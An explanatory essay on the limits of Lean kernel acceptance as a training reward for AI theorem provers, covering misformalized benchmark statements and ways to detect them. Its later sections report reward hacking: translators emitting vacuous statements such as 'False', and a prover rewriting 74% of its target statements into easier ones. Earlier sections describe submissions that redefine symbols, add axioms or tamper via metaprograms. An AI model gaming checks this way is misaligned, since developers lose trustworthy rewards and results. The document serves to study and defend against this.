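# Where kernel-checked proofs fall short as a reward for training theorem provers

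## From a Lean proof to a training reward

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal mathematics one logical step at a time. The one mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). For years people wrote Lean proofs by hand, but language models now also write them in bulk. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is 13 million lines long, and AI generated it in 11 days. Nobody is going to read a proof that long, so confidence in it has to come largely from Lean's check.

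The check also gives developers a way to train models to write proofs. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For a theorem prover (here, a language model that writes Lean proofs, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 or Kimina-Prover), the natural score is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. This score, called the final reward, comes only at the end of an attempt, and nearly every attempt at a hard theorem scores 0. Developers may therefore add auxiliary rewards, such as credit for each solved subgoal, a score from a second model that acts as a critic, or a bonus for a short proof. Those who think auxiliary rewards are safe tend to cite the final reward as a safeguard, arguing that nobody can fool a proof checker.

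### One theorem, from claim to reward

Take the claim that if n is even, then m times n is even, whatever m may be. The textbook chapter Mathematics in Lean's *Introduction* uses it as an example. In Lean 4 it can look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem even_product : ∀ m n : ℕ, Even n → Even (m * n) := by
  rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The text between the theorem's name and `:=` is the formal statement. `ℕ` is Lean's type of natural numbers, which includes 0, and `Even n` abbreviates "there is a k with n = k + k". A person or a model chose these symbols to express the informal claim. Lean never receives the informal claim, so it cannot check whether the formal statement matches it.

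Everything after `by` is a list of tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. `rintro` names the two numbers, the k that makes n even, and the equation n = k + k. `use` supplies m × k as the number whose double should equal m × n. `rw` replaces n with k + k, which leaves the equation m × (k + k) = m × k + m × k, and `ring` proves that by ordinary algebra.

In Lean, the proof is a term assembled by running the tactic script. The elaborator, the part of Lean that turns source text into fully explicit terms, does this. In Lean's logic a proposition is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type, so a proof term looks much like a small program. The proof term for this theorem is a function that takes m, n and evidence that n is even, meaning a number k together with a proof that n = k + k. It returns evidence that m × n is even, consisting of the number m × k and a proof that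 m × n = m × k + m × k. Different scripts can produce the same term, as an example in Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics* shows with two scripts.

The term and the statement then go to the kernel, the small program that checks every step of a finished proof. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, the kernel works out the term's type from its parts. It then unfolds definitions and carries out computations to test whether that type agrees with the theorem's statement. Here the two agree, so Lean adds `even_product` to the environment, which is essentially a table that maps names to the definitions, theorems and axioms in force at that point. The line `import Mathlib` filled this table before the theorem began, and its entries determine what `Even` and `*` mean.

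The last stage happens outside Lean. A harness, the software that runs Lean on a submission and turns the result into a reward, finds no error in Lean's output and returns 1. If `ring` had failed, Lean would have printed an error and the harness would have returned 0. This number is the only information the training algorithm receives about the proof's quality. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) presents the kernel as the "trust boundary" of this sequence. The kernel provides mathematical certainty at a single point, and everything before and after it needs some other kind of validation.

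### Why the rest of Lean can go untrusted

`ring` is a complicated program, so a bug in it would not be surprising. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, the worst outcome of a tactic bug is "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof". A tactic can only build a proof term, which the kernel checks regardless of how the tactic found it. This design satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, which allows any method of finding a proof as long as the result is an object that a small checker can verify. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a cryptographic certificate, which an untrusted party produces and a verifier checks.

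The kernel can stay small because the elaborator does the laborious work first. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the kernel performs no unification (working out the details that an author left implicit) and has no syntactic check that recursive functions terminate, since the elaborator has already rewritten them in a form that guarantees termination. When Dvořák (2025) asked about the kernel's size on the Lean forum, in *Trusted codebase size*, Floris van Doorn guessed that Lean's own kernel has about 20,000 lines and that independently written kernels have 6,000 to 8,000. The independent kernels recheck exported proofs, so a mistake in one kernel may show up as a disagreement with another.

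The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof's acceptance to mean what people think it means. It includes the kernel, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds the soundness of the logic, the hardware, the operating system and, for any proof that nobody exports and rechecks, Lean's parser and elaborator. The elaborator also translates the theorem statement. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive concedes that a bug there can turn the author's statement into a different one, though it cannot make an invalid proof valid. The contributor thinks it extremely unlikely that a mistranslated statement would still pass the type check and be provable in the way its author expected.

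That is reasonably reassuring when an author is not looking for such slips, but less so when the submission can interfere with the elaborator, as it can in Lean. Metaprogramming is Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file and can build terms, change notation or alter the environment. Tactics like `ring` are metaprograms, so the feature is worth keeping. But the code that processes a command can also perform arbitrary input and output, so compiling a submission also executes it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes putting Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox before trying to compile it, because AI-generated code can in theory delete all the files on a machine.

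### The three standard axioms

The kernel checks that a conclusion follows from what the environment already holds, and some of what it holds has no proof. An axiom is a constant that somebody simply postulates. Lean's *Axioms* gives three on which ordinary mathematics in Lean relies:

- `propext`, propositional extensionality: if a ↔ b, then a = b. Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
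- `Quot.sound`: if a relation r holds between a and b, then a and b become the same element of the quotient by r. Mathlib builds the real numbers, among other types, from a quotient.
- `Classical.choice`: from a proof that a type has some element, obtain an element. The law of excluded middle, on which every proposition is either true or false, follows from it, as teaching notes from Lean Forward record.

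There is good reason to think these are harmless. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) cites earlier work showing that Lean's theory is consistent if standard set theory is consistent with the existence of enough inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. Lean 4 added features that keep the earlier proof from applying directly, though later work covers some of them.

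A Lean file can declare axioms beyond the three standard ones, and Lean cannot test whether they are consistent with the rest. Lean's documentation derives 2 = 5 in one line from a false axiom. The kernel is right to accept this derivation, because 2 = 5 does follow from that axiom. Lean's safeguard is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from the theorems it cites.

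### Success and acceptance

Let S, true success, be the event that a submission contains a valid proof of the claim that the problem's author intended. Let A, acceptance, be the event that the harness reports an accepted proof. The developer wants S and pays for A: the final reward is 1 when A occurs and 0 otherwise. An attempt with A but without S is a false acceptance. An attempt with S but without A is a missed success. The average final reward is therefore

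P(A) = P(S) + P(A and not S) − P(S and not A).

The two errors push the average in opposite directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that faults in Lean problem sets can raise or lower a prover's reported score. These errors may cancel in a published score, but they do not cancel in training. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts are true successes, but the harness misses 4 of them and accepts 4 worthless submissions. The score is still 30, which is correct, but the training algorithm reinforces 4 bad attempts and gives no reward for 4 good ones.

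Some missed successes are hard to avoid. A harness needs a time limit, because in practice a check that will never finish looks the same as a slow one, and a valid proof will occasionally exceed the limit. Missed successes lose some training signal, but a false acceptance does more damage because it teaches the prover to produce something the developer does not want.

Acceptance implies true success when five conditions hold together:

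1. The formal statement is faithful, so that it expresses the intended claim.
2. The proof that the kernel checked is a proof of that statement, with the same definitions behind it.
3. The proof depends only on permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
4. The kernel is correct, and accepts only valid derivations in a sound logic.
5. The harness reports truthfully what happened.

The argument starts from the reward. The harness reports an acceptance and the report is true, so the kernel accepted a term. The kernel is correct, so the term proves its theorem from the axioms it uses. Those axioms are all permitted, so the theorem holds by the usual standards of mathematics. The theorem is the one stated in the problem, and that statement expresses the intended claim. So the submission proves the intended claim, which is S.

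If any one of these conditions is missing, the argument has a gap, and the evenness theorem can illustrate each case. If the translator had mistakenly added the assumption that m is also even, the kernel would accept a proof of a weaker theorem. A submission might redefine `Even` and prove something about the new definition, or declare the claim as an axiom and then cite it. The kernel might accept a bad term because of a soundness bug, an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, and Carneiro acknowledges that Lean 4's kernel has had some. A harness that checks only for the absence of an error message would give an empty file a reward of 1.

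A proof accepted under a broken condition can still be valid. For example, a kernel with a bug still correctly checks any proof that doesn't trigger the bug. But acceptance no longer guarantees that a proof is valid, and how much that matters depends on whether anything makes submissions more likely to trigger the fault.

### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* bases the amount of checking on the kind of proof. It calls a proof attempt honest when the goal is to create a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, and its tactics may have bugs, but it contains no code that clearly serves only to circumvent the system. Malicious code "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", attacks the system, or exploits its bugs. The manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in this second class.

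The manual gives no argument for the placement, but its examples of high-risk settings suggest the reason. They put unaligned AI alongside proof marketplaces and competitions with high rewards, where somebody benefits from acceptance whether or not the proof is any good. A prover in reinforcement learning is in much the same position, even without the intent to deceive that "malicious" suggests. A human author who finds that Lean accepts a worthless file will probably delete it or report the bug, but a prover that produces the same file gets a reward of 1, and training makes similar files more likely. The word "unreviewed" also matters. A competent reader would spot an added axiom or an odd redefinition of `Even`, but reinforcement learning produces far too many attempts for anyone to read them all.

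According to the manual, light checks are enough for honest work. Double check marks in the editor show that the kernel accepted the theorem, given everything in the current file and its imports. `#print axioms` exposes unfinished proofs and extra axioms among the theorem's dependencies. The lean4checker tool replays the stored declarations through the kernel to catch anything a metaprogram added without a check. All three are reliable only if the authors have not changed how Lean interprets the statement or compromised the machine.

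The manual recommends always using comparator when a proof may be malicious. This tool checks a submission against a separate challenge file, written in a trusted environment, that contains the statements with their proofs left blank. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof term, and validates it outside the sandbox, where the submission's code cannot interfere. A positive verdict means that the statements and every definition they use match the challenge file exactly, that all the configured kernels accept the proofs, and that the proofs use only permitted axioms.

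This deals with the second and third conditions. Using several kernels also reduces the kernel correctness condition to two assumptions, that the kernels don't all share a bug and that Lean's logic is sound. The harness condition becomes an assumption that comparator's own code works and that its sandbox is secure. Comparator doesn't address faithfulness. If the challenge file contains a mistaken statement, comparator will enforce that statement exactly as written, because Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement "but not whether it is the intended statement".

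## Formal statements that do not say what was meant

A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim it should express, and no kernel check can detect it. This section covers statements that are already wrong when the prover receives them. Cases where the prover itself writes or alters the statement are a separate problem.

Wrong statements get into training because provers need far more problems than people can translate by hand. *Aristotle* (2025), a paper on Harmonic's prover of the same name, gives this shortage as the reason for autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into Lean. Harmonic's system drafts a formal statement, judges it partly from Lean's feedback, and corrects it. That feedback helps with statements that don't compile, but a statement can compile and still misstate the original problem.

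### How translations go wrong

A theorem has hypotheses, which the prover may assume, and a conclusion, which it must prove. If the translator leaves out a hypothesis, the theorem claims more than it should, and often it becomes false. One olympiad problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerns 997 points in a plane. Colour the midpoint of every pair red, and prove that there are at least 1991 red points. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce an early translation:

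```
theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
    (red_points points).card ≥ 1991
```

The first line assigns a point of the plane to each of 997 labels but does not require the points to be different. All the labels can therefore share one point, in which case there is only one red point. The corrected version adds the hypothesis `Function.Injective points`, which requires different labels to have different points.

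Some omissions are harmless. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises, the translator of a linear algebra problem forgot to assume that the vector space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this assumption essential, but the result holds for every vector space given the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts, so the translation is just more general than the textbook problem.

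An omission from the conclusion makes the theorem easier. A 1983 olympiad problem takes a triangle with sides a, b and c, and an expression S built from them. It asks for a proof that S is never negative, and for the cases in which S is 0. Several versions of the benchmark miniF2F have only this conclusion, with S written out:

```
0 ≤ S
```

A complete translation would add `S = 0 ↔ a = b ∧ b = c`, since S is 0 exactly when the three sides are equal. Without it, a prover gets the full reward for answering half of the question. A translation can also easily omit a condition on an object that the prover has to find. One ProofNet exercise asks for a prime p dividing 312 such that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup. A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p, and normality is an extra symmetry property. The translation, `∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow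 p G), P.Normal`, does not require p to be prime, so p can be 1 and the subgroup containing only the identity element satisfies the statement.

Other mistakes come from Lean's arithmetic. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. A translator might write:

```
IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5
```

The statement doesn't specify what type of number n is, so Lean treats it as a natural number, and division of natural numbers discards the remainder. Both 1/2 and 5/9 are then 0, so 5 fails the test. The smallest n that passes is 9, so the statement is false.

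Subtraction of natural numbers also has a trap, because Lean cuts the result off at zero, so that 2 − 3 = 0. Another problem gives a formula for a quantity on day t, with t between 1 and 6, and asks when the quantity equals 160. The answer is day 2, and the translation claims:

```
t^2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2
```

For t = 2 the first two terms give 4 − 24, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the left side is 180 and the claim is false.

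Division by zero produces no error in Lean. A Lean function has to return something for every input, and the authors of mathlib chose 0 as the value of a/0. This makes the following statement provable, with x = 0, although no real number has this property in ordinary mathematics:

```
∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
```

Finally, the hypotheses may contradict each other. Everything follows from a contradiction, so such a theorem is true whatever its conclusion is. Mathematicians call it vacuous. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite repeating word W whose shortest period is N, and an early translation expressed "shortest" like this:

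```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The hypothesis rules out every period smaller than N, including 0. But 0 is a period of every word, since shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that derives this contradiction in a few lines and concludes the theorem from it, without reasoning about words. CombiBench's maintainers have since fixed the hypothesis by excluding the case N' = 0.

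### Fermat and Goldbach, misstated

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a short example on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version, which is equivalent to this one, looks right at first glance:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ¬ (a^n + b^n = c^n)
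```

The statement is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including 0. When a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the condition n ≥ 3 holds, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Setting a = 0 gives infinitely many other counterexamples, because the equation becomes bⁿ = cⁿ, which holds whenever b = c. Requiring a and b to be positive rules out every counterexample.

Lean compiles the false version of Fermat's theorem because a false proposition is still a proposition, but no proof of it can compile. A prover that had a complete proof of the real theorem would still score 0 on this problem.

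A small slip can also have the opposite effect. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture. The intended claim is that every even number n from 6 upward is the sum of two odd primes, p + q = n. In ordinary arithmetic it makes no difference whether one writes p + q = n or p + q − n = 0. Karazoupis used the second form with natural numbers, which in outline gives:

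```
∀ n : ℕ, 6 ≤ n → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q - n = 0
```

With subtraction cut off at zero, p + q − n is 0 in Lean whenever p + q is at most n. The statement therefore requires only two odd primes whose sum does not exceed n. Since n is at least 6, taking both primes to be 3 proves the statement for every n.

Comparator Live, a version of the comparator tool, reported that all six of its kernel checks accepted this proof. The proof adds no axioms and uses the standard definitions of primes and subtraction, but for n = 20 it gives 3 + 3. Karazoupis checked the pair with exact integers and found it wrong for 999,997 of 999,998 targets, all except n = 6. Additional kernels did not help because each checked the same weakened statement.

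### What each error does to the reward

Every attempt at the misstated Fermat theorem scores 0, so the training algorithm has no successful attempt to reinforce, and the computing time is wasted. Unprovable problems are also dangerous. If a statement is false and Lean's logic is consistent, no valid proof exists, so any attempt that earns a reward must have exploited a fault somewhere else.

A proof of the Goldbach variant takes only a few lines and earns full reward. The prover correctly proved the statement it received. But training will reinforce whatever produced the proof, and on the CombiBench problem that was a search for contradictory hypotheses. Such a search is a good habit in mathematics, where proofs by contradiction are common, but it gives very little evidence of whether the prover can do combinatorics.

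Some unfaithful statements have little effect on the reward. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a large public collection of research problems in Lean and reports an audit of 100 statements from it. At least 14 were unfaithful. Of these, 7 were slightly different problems that were at least as hard as the originals, 4 were unprovable, and 3 were weaker than intended. In this sample, only those 3 could have led to a reward for proving too little, and at most 2 of them had trivial shortcuts. People with relevant expertise review this collection, so the error rate would probably be higher among statements that a model translates in bulk.

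### Faults in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran the widest check of published problem sets. It covered 13 released variants of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench, which developers commonly use to compare provers. Most of their checkers look for risky operations. For example, when a checker finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, it tries to prove b ≤ a from the theorem's hypotheses. If it succeeds, the subtraction is safe. Otherwise, the checker reports it.

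The checker reported 4,833 findings, including 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 subtractions of natural numbers. Each finding is only a warning, because the statement may already guard against the problem in a form that the checker missed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found 42 real problems and 13 false alarms.

Of the findings, 398 have a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample or a contradiction derived from the hypotheses. Half of these, 199, are axiom declarations in one variant of ProverBench, which are a different kind of fault from a mistranslation. Counterexamples account for 79.

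Neither total is an error rate. The variants contain 10,318 problems, but they overlap heavily. Seven are versions of miniF2F, two of which have identical formalizations split differently, and FormalMATH appears both in full and as a selection of 425 problems. One bad statement can therefore be counted several times, and it can also trigger several checkers. But the checkers cannot detect when half of a question has been left out, so they miss some of the errors that matter most for training.

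Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested how such errors affect scores. They took 20 problems with certified faults from four datasets, corrected the statements by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. In a separate comparison, the provers' pass rates fell on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired the weakened statements. The first test is small and used problems chosen for being broken, so it can't show how inaccurate a typical benchmark score is. But it does show that provers were getting no credit for some problems they could solve.

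### Erdős Problem 124

In late November 2025, the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Buzzard warned that "before everyone goes crazy" someone who knew the problem should confirm that the Lean statement was right.

Bloom considered the proof correct and agreed that it settled a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. Aristotle solved the easier one, which appears in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. As far as Bloom could tell, the proof had no bearing on the harder version. Bloom put the solved problem at the level of a mathematical competition and suggested, as pure speculation, that Erdős might have meant the harder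 version in 1997 and miswritten it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms of a given sequence.

The Lean statement contained a translation error, an unintended extra hypothesis, but according to *Formal Conjectures* Aristotle's proof never used it. The important difference was between Erdős's 1996 and 1997 versions, and nobody could have found it by comparing the Lean file with the 1997 wording without knowing the 1996 paper. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the case as a misformalization that Aristotle exploited.

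Errors in the source seem to be much rarer than errors in translation. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have classified 291 misformalizations that they fixed. In 252, the informal text was accurate and explicit, and the translator got it wrong. Another 23 came from conventions that the text left unstated, and 16 came from errors in the source. The proportions may partly reflect what people look for, since a Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket without knowing the history of a problem.

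### Tests for false and vacuous statements

Counterexample search is the test that takes the least compute. The checker from Ammanamanchi and colleagues tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and looks for a case where the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. A search like this would find the zeros in Buzzard's version of Fermat almost immediately. A counterexample proves that the formal statement is false, but the method works only when Lean can decide each case by computation, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that the statement is true.

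A broader approach is to use a prover to try to prove the statement's negation. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for autoformalization, gives DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B two attempts at each statement and two at its negation, then labels the statement "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive". A refutation shows that the formal statement is false, although the informal claim may be false too. The inconclusive group is harder to interpret because it contains both true statements the prover couldn't prove and false ones it couldn't refute. Stronger provers shrink this group. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run DeepMind's AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove their statements, and when they inspect the results by hand, they mainly find misformalizations.

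Neither method detects vacuous theorems, because they are true. The test for them is to ignore the conclusion and try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. This is easy for the CombiBench problem, since Lean's simplifier can prove that 0 is a period. As with the other tests, success is conclusive, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent.

The Goldbach variant passes all three tests, since it is true and its hypotheses are consistent. Some weakened statements can be detected when the problem has a single correct answer. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses the fact that a faithful statement of such a problem cannot be proved for two different answers. The test flagged 225 statements, 6.1% of those examined. Two judges agreed that 187 were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. When told that two answers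 had passed Lean and asked why, both judges changed their minds about all 17. They may have been deferring to the hint, but proofs of two different answers are strong evidence that a statement is unfaithful, so the judges had probably missed something the first time.

For a theorem with no answer to vary, a surprisingly easy proof may be the only automatic warning that the formal statement is wrong. Harmonic filters out trivial proofs before training, and when a problem comes with an informal proof, a judge also predicts whether the formal proof is faithful to it. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect any proof of an open problem by hand, which is impractical in a training run.

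Developers screen statements before training. According to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), their pipelines use quality scores from models, checks for contradictory hypotheses, and judgments about whether a whole statement is faithful. Developers use these filters to decide whether to keep a statement, but the filters don't identify which part of it is wrong, so they are of little use for repairing it.

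### Review by models and people

Only comparing the formal statement with the informal claim can find every kind of misformalization. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how well language models make this comparison on 92 labelled problems. The models checked each problem for six kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, found 87% of the labelled errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported matched the labels. GPT-5.2 found 91%, and 24% of its reports matched. A model got no credit for noticing a real error but putting it in the wrong category. Both models were fairly good at spotting wrong definitions but poor at spotting wrong logical structure.

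Those models are about a year old, and newer ones have found errors that experts missed. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal into Lean. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote every statement by hand and reviewed it in depth. The team then ran three rounds of review with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and people checked the findings. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. For another 7 papers, they found that the published theorem was false as written, usually because a trivial assumption was missing. In one case, an inequality failed when a quantity was 1 and its logarithm was therefore 0.

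Careful expert review alone left errors in more than a fifth of these statements. Combined human and AI review has done better so far. Nobody has reported another misformalization since the release, although outside teams have submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. The prompt probably helped, because it told the models to test special cases and look for easy proofs or disproofs as well as read the statements. But reviewing 50 statements this way was slow. Browning and colleagues also note that Formal Conjectures, which has its own human and AI review, had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations by October 2, 2026.

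A model's review of its own work is less reliable. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false statements that survived several rounds of an AI agent's self-review during the building of a Lean library for statistical learning theory. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic changes to the proof. In each case a person eventually constructed a counterexample. *AI4SLT* recommends treating repeated failure as a reason to recheck the statement. A training pipeline can likewise recheck the statements of problems that no attempt solves, though most of those problems may just be hard.

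People are an imperfect standard too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a test from the autoformalization project ReForm that found even human experts made semantic errors at substantial rates.

There may also be a theoretical limit on faithful translation. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). If they are right, no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, so the error rate on a particular set of olympiad problems could still be very low. They also object that some Lean proofs don't follow the written proofs they are meant to verify. This is a problem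 for anyone validating the written argument, but it is acceptable in a reward for proving theorems as long as the formal statement is faithful.

### Statements that rest on long definitions

In the examples so far, the error was visible in a few lines. But a theorem's meaning also depends on every definition it uses, and an error in one of those is invisible in the theorem itself. *Formal Conjectures* records an early definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd:

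```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Here `i` ranges over every power of the variable, not just those up to the polynomial's degree. The coefficients above the degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfies the definition. Any theorem that assumes `HasOddCoeffs f` is therefore vacuously true, even if the rest of it is translated correctly. The corrected definition restricts `i` to powers up to the degree.

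One defence is to prove small facts about each new definition. An attempt to prove that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed this error. Such tests and supporting facts make up 36.4% of the statements in Formal Conjectures. Another defence is to choose problems that need few definitions. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, considers the risk of misformalization relatively low for such problems because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations. But using only these problems limits training to a narrow part of mathematics. Browning and colleagues considered 207 *Annals* papers, rated 74 in the two hardest categories for stating the main theorem, and formalized none of those 74.

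The amount of code someone must read to check a formal statement grows quickly in advanced subjects. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib, which doesn't yet have the necessary definitions. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in October 2026. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

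Buzzard thinks that by far the best evidence that this formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so a proof rules out any faulty definition that removes a group from the list, because the theorem would then be false. But a faulty definition could also make the list too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove, and a proof doesn't rule that out. This evidence is weaker still in reinforcement learning, because the prover tries a great many statements and earns rewards only on those it can prove, and the weakened ones are the easiest to prove.

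## Statements written or changed by the prover

A prover that receives a fixed statement can benefit from a translation error but cannot introduce one. Some training setups give the prover more control over the statement. A single system may translate a text into Lean and then prove its own translation, or the harness may supply the statement but let the submission change what the statement's symbols mean.

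### Why the reward favours weak translations

Suppose a system reads an informal theorem, writes a Lean statement and a proof, and earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts both. Lean doesn't check whether the statement matches the informal theorem, so the system is more likely to earn the reward if it chooses a statement that is easier to prove, and weaker statements are usually easier.

Slides from a VIASM (2026) mini-course in Hanoi give a small example. The claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and a faithful translation is `∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p`. This also compiles:

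```
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

No prime equals 4, so the hypotheses contradict each other and the theorem is vacuous. Its proof takes two short steps.

A rare mistake of this kind can account for most of the rewards. Say a system makes 1,000 attempts at a hard theorem, translating it faithfully in 900 and vacuously in 100. If it proves 5% of the faithful statements and all of the vacuous ones, it gets 45 rewards for faithful translations and 100 for vacuous ones, so 69% of the rewards go to vacuous translations. Training then makes vacuous translations more common in the next round. The problem gets worse as theorems get harder, because the system proves fewer of the faithful statements.

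### Experiments on trained translators

In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested what a translator learns when part of its reward is missing. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on the 859 problems in miniF2F and ProofNet without showing them any human translations. Under the full reward, a translation earns 1 if Lean accepts the statement with its proof left blank and a second language model judges that the statement matches the problem. Otherwise it earns 0.

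Without the judge, every translation compiled and none matched its problem. One problem asks for a proof that a holomorphic function (a differentiable function of a complex variable) is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model's answer was:

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False
```

When trained without the Lean check, the model copied English from the problem into its answers. The judge approved 74.66% of these answers, but only 0.27% compiled. Training with both checks raised the share of ProofNet translations that passed both from 4.04% to 26.15%.

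None of these rewards required a proof. Requiring one would have ruled out `False`, which has no proof, but `True` would still have passed. So whether the reward favours faithful statements depends entirely on how well the judge recognises them.

Huang and colleagues tested the judges on correct human translations and deliberately spoiled ones. DeepSeek-V3, the judge for most of the training, rejected 93.53% of the spoiled ProofNet translations, but also 23% of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they used for evaluation, rejected 79.68% of the spoiled ones. At that rate, if a translator produces eight wrong translations of the same problem and the judge's errors are independent, the judge has about a 16% chance (0.7968⁸) of rejecting all eight. Huang and colleagues therefore warn against using the judge to pick from many samples. The warning also applies to training, because reinforcement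 learning picks from many samples too.

The researchers found no evidence that their translator had learned to fool the judge. In a manual review of 100 samples, people approved 38.8% of its compiled translations and the Qwen judge approved 50.4%. For an existing translator that hadn't trained on this reward, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%, so reinforcement learning did not widen the gap. This is fairly reassuring, but the comparison used the evaluation judge, and most of the training used a different one. The figures for the trained translator also imply that people would have rejected at least 23% of the translations the judge approved.

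Even the sample that Huang and colleagues print from the translator trained with both checks is vacuous. It translates the same problem about holomorphic functions, and its first hypothesis begins:

```
∀ (z : ℂ), ∀ (U : Set ℂ), IsOpen U ∧ ...
```

The first hypothesis is that every set of complex numbers is open. A set with a single point is not open, so the hypothesis is false and any conclusion follows from it. The second hypothesis is that when two values of f are equal, their imaginary parts are equal, which is true of every function. It should have been that the imaginary part of f is constant.

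*ReForm* (2025) uses the same two-part reward and adds auxiliary rewards for accurate criticism of the model's own drafts. The model loses credit for calling a draft faithful when discrepancies remain. This may well help, but a language model still judges faithfulness. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes compilation as "only a validity check".

A prover that can revise its work may also change the statement it was asked to prove. *GAR* (2025) trained Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a prover that corrects its own failed attempts, with and without a penalty for modifying statements. Without the penalty, the prover used its corrections to simplify the statements, and by the fourth training step it had modified 74% of them at least once. With the penalty, the rate stayed below 40%, which is still high. Rewarding only proofs of the original statement would remove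 the incentive to change it.

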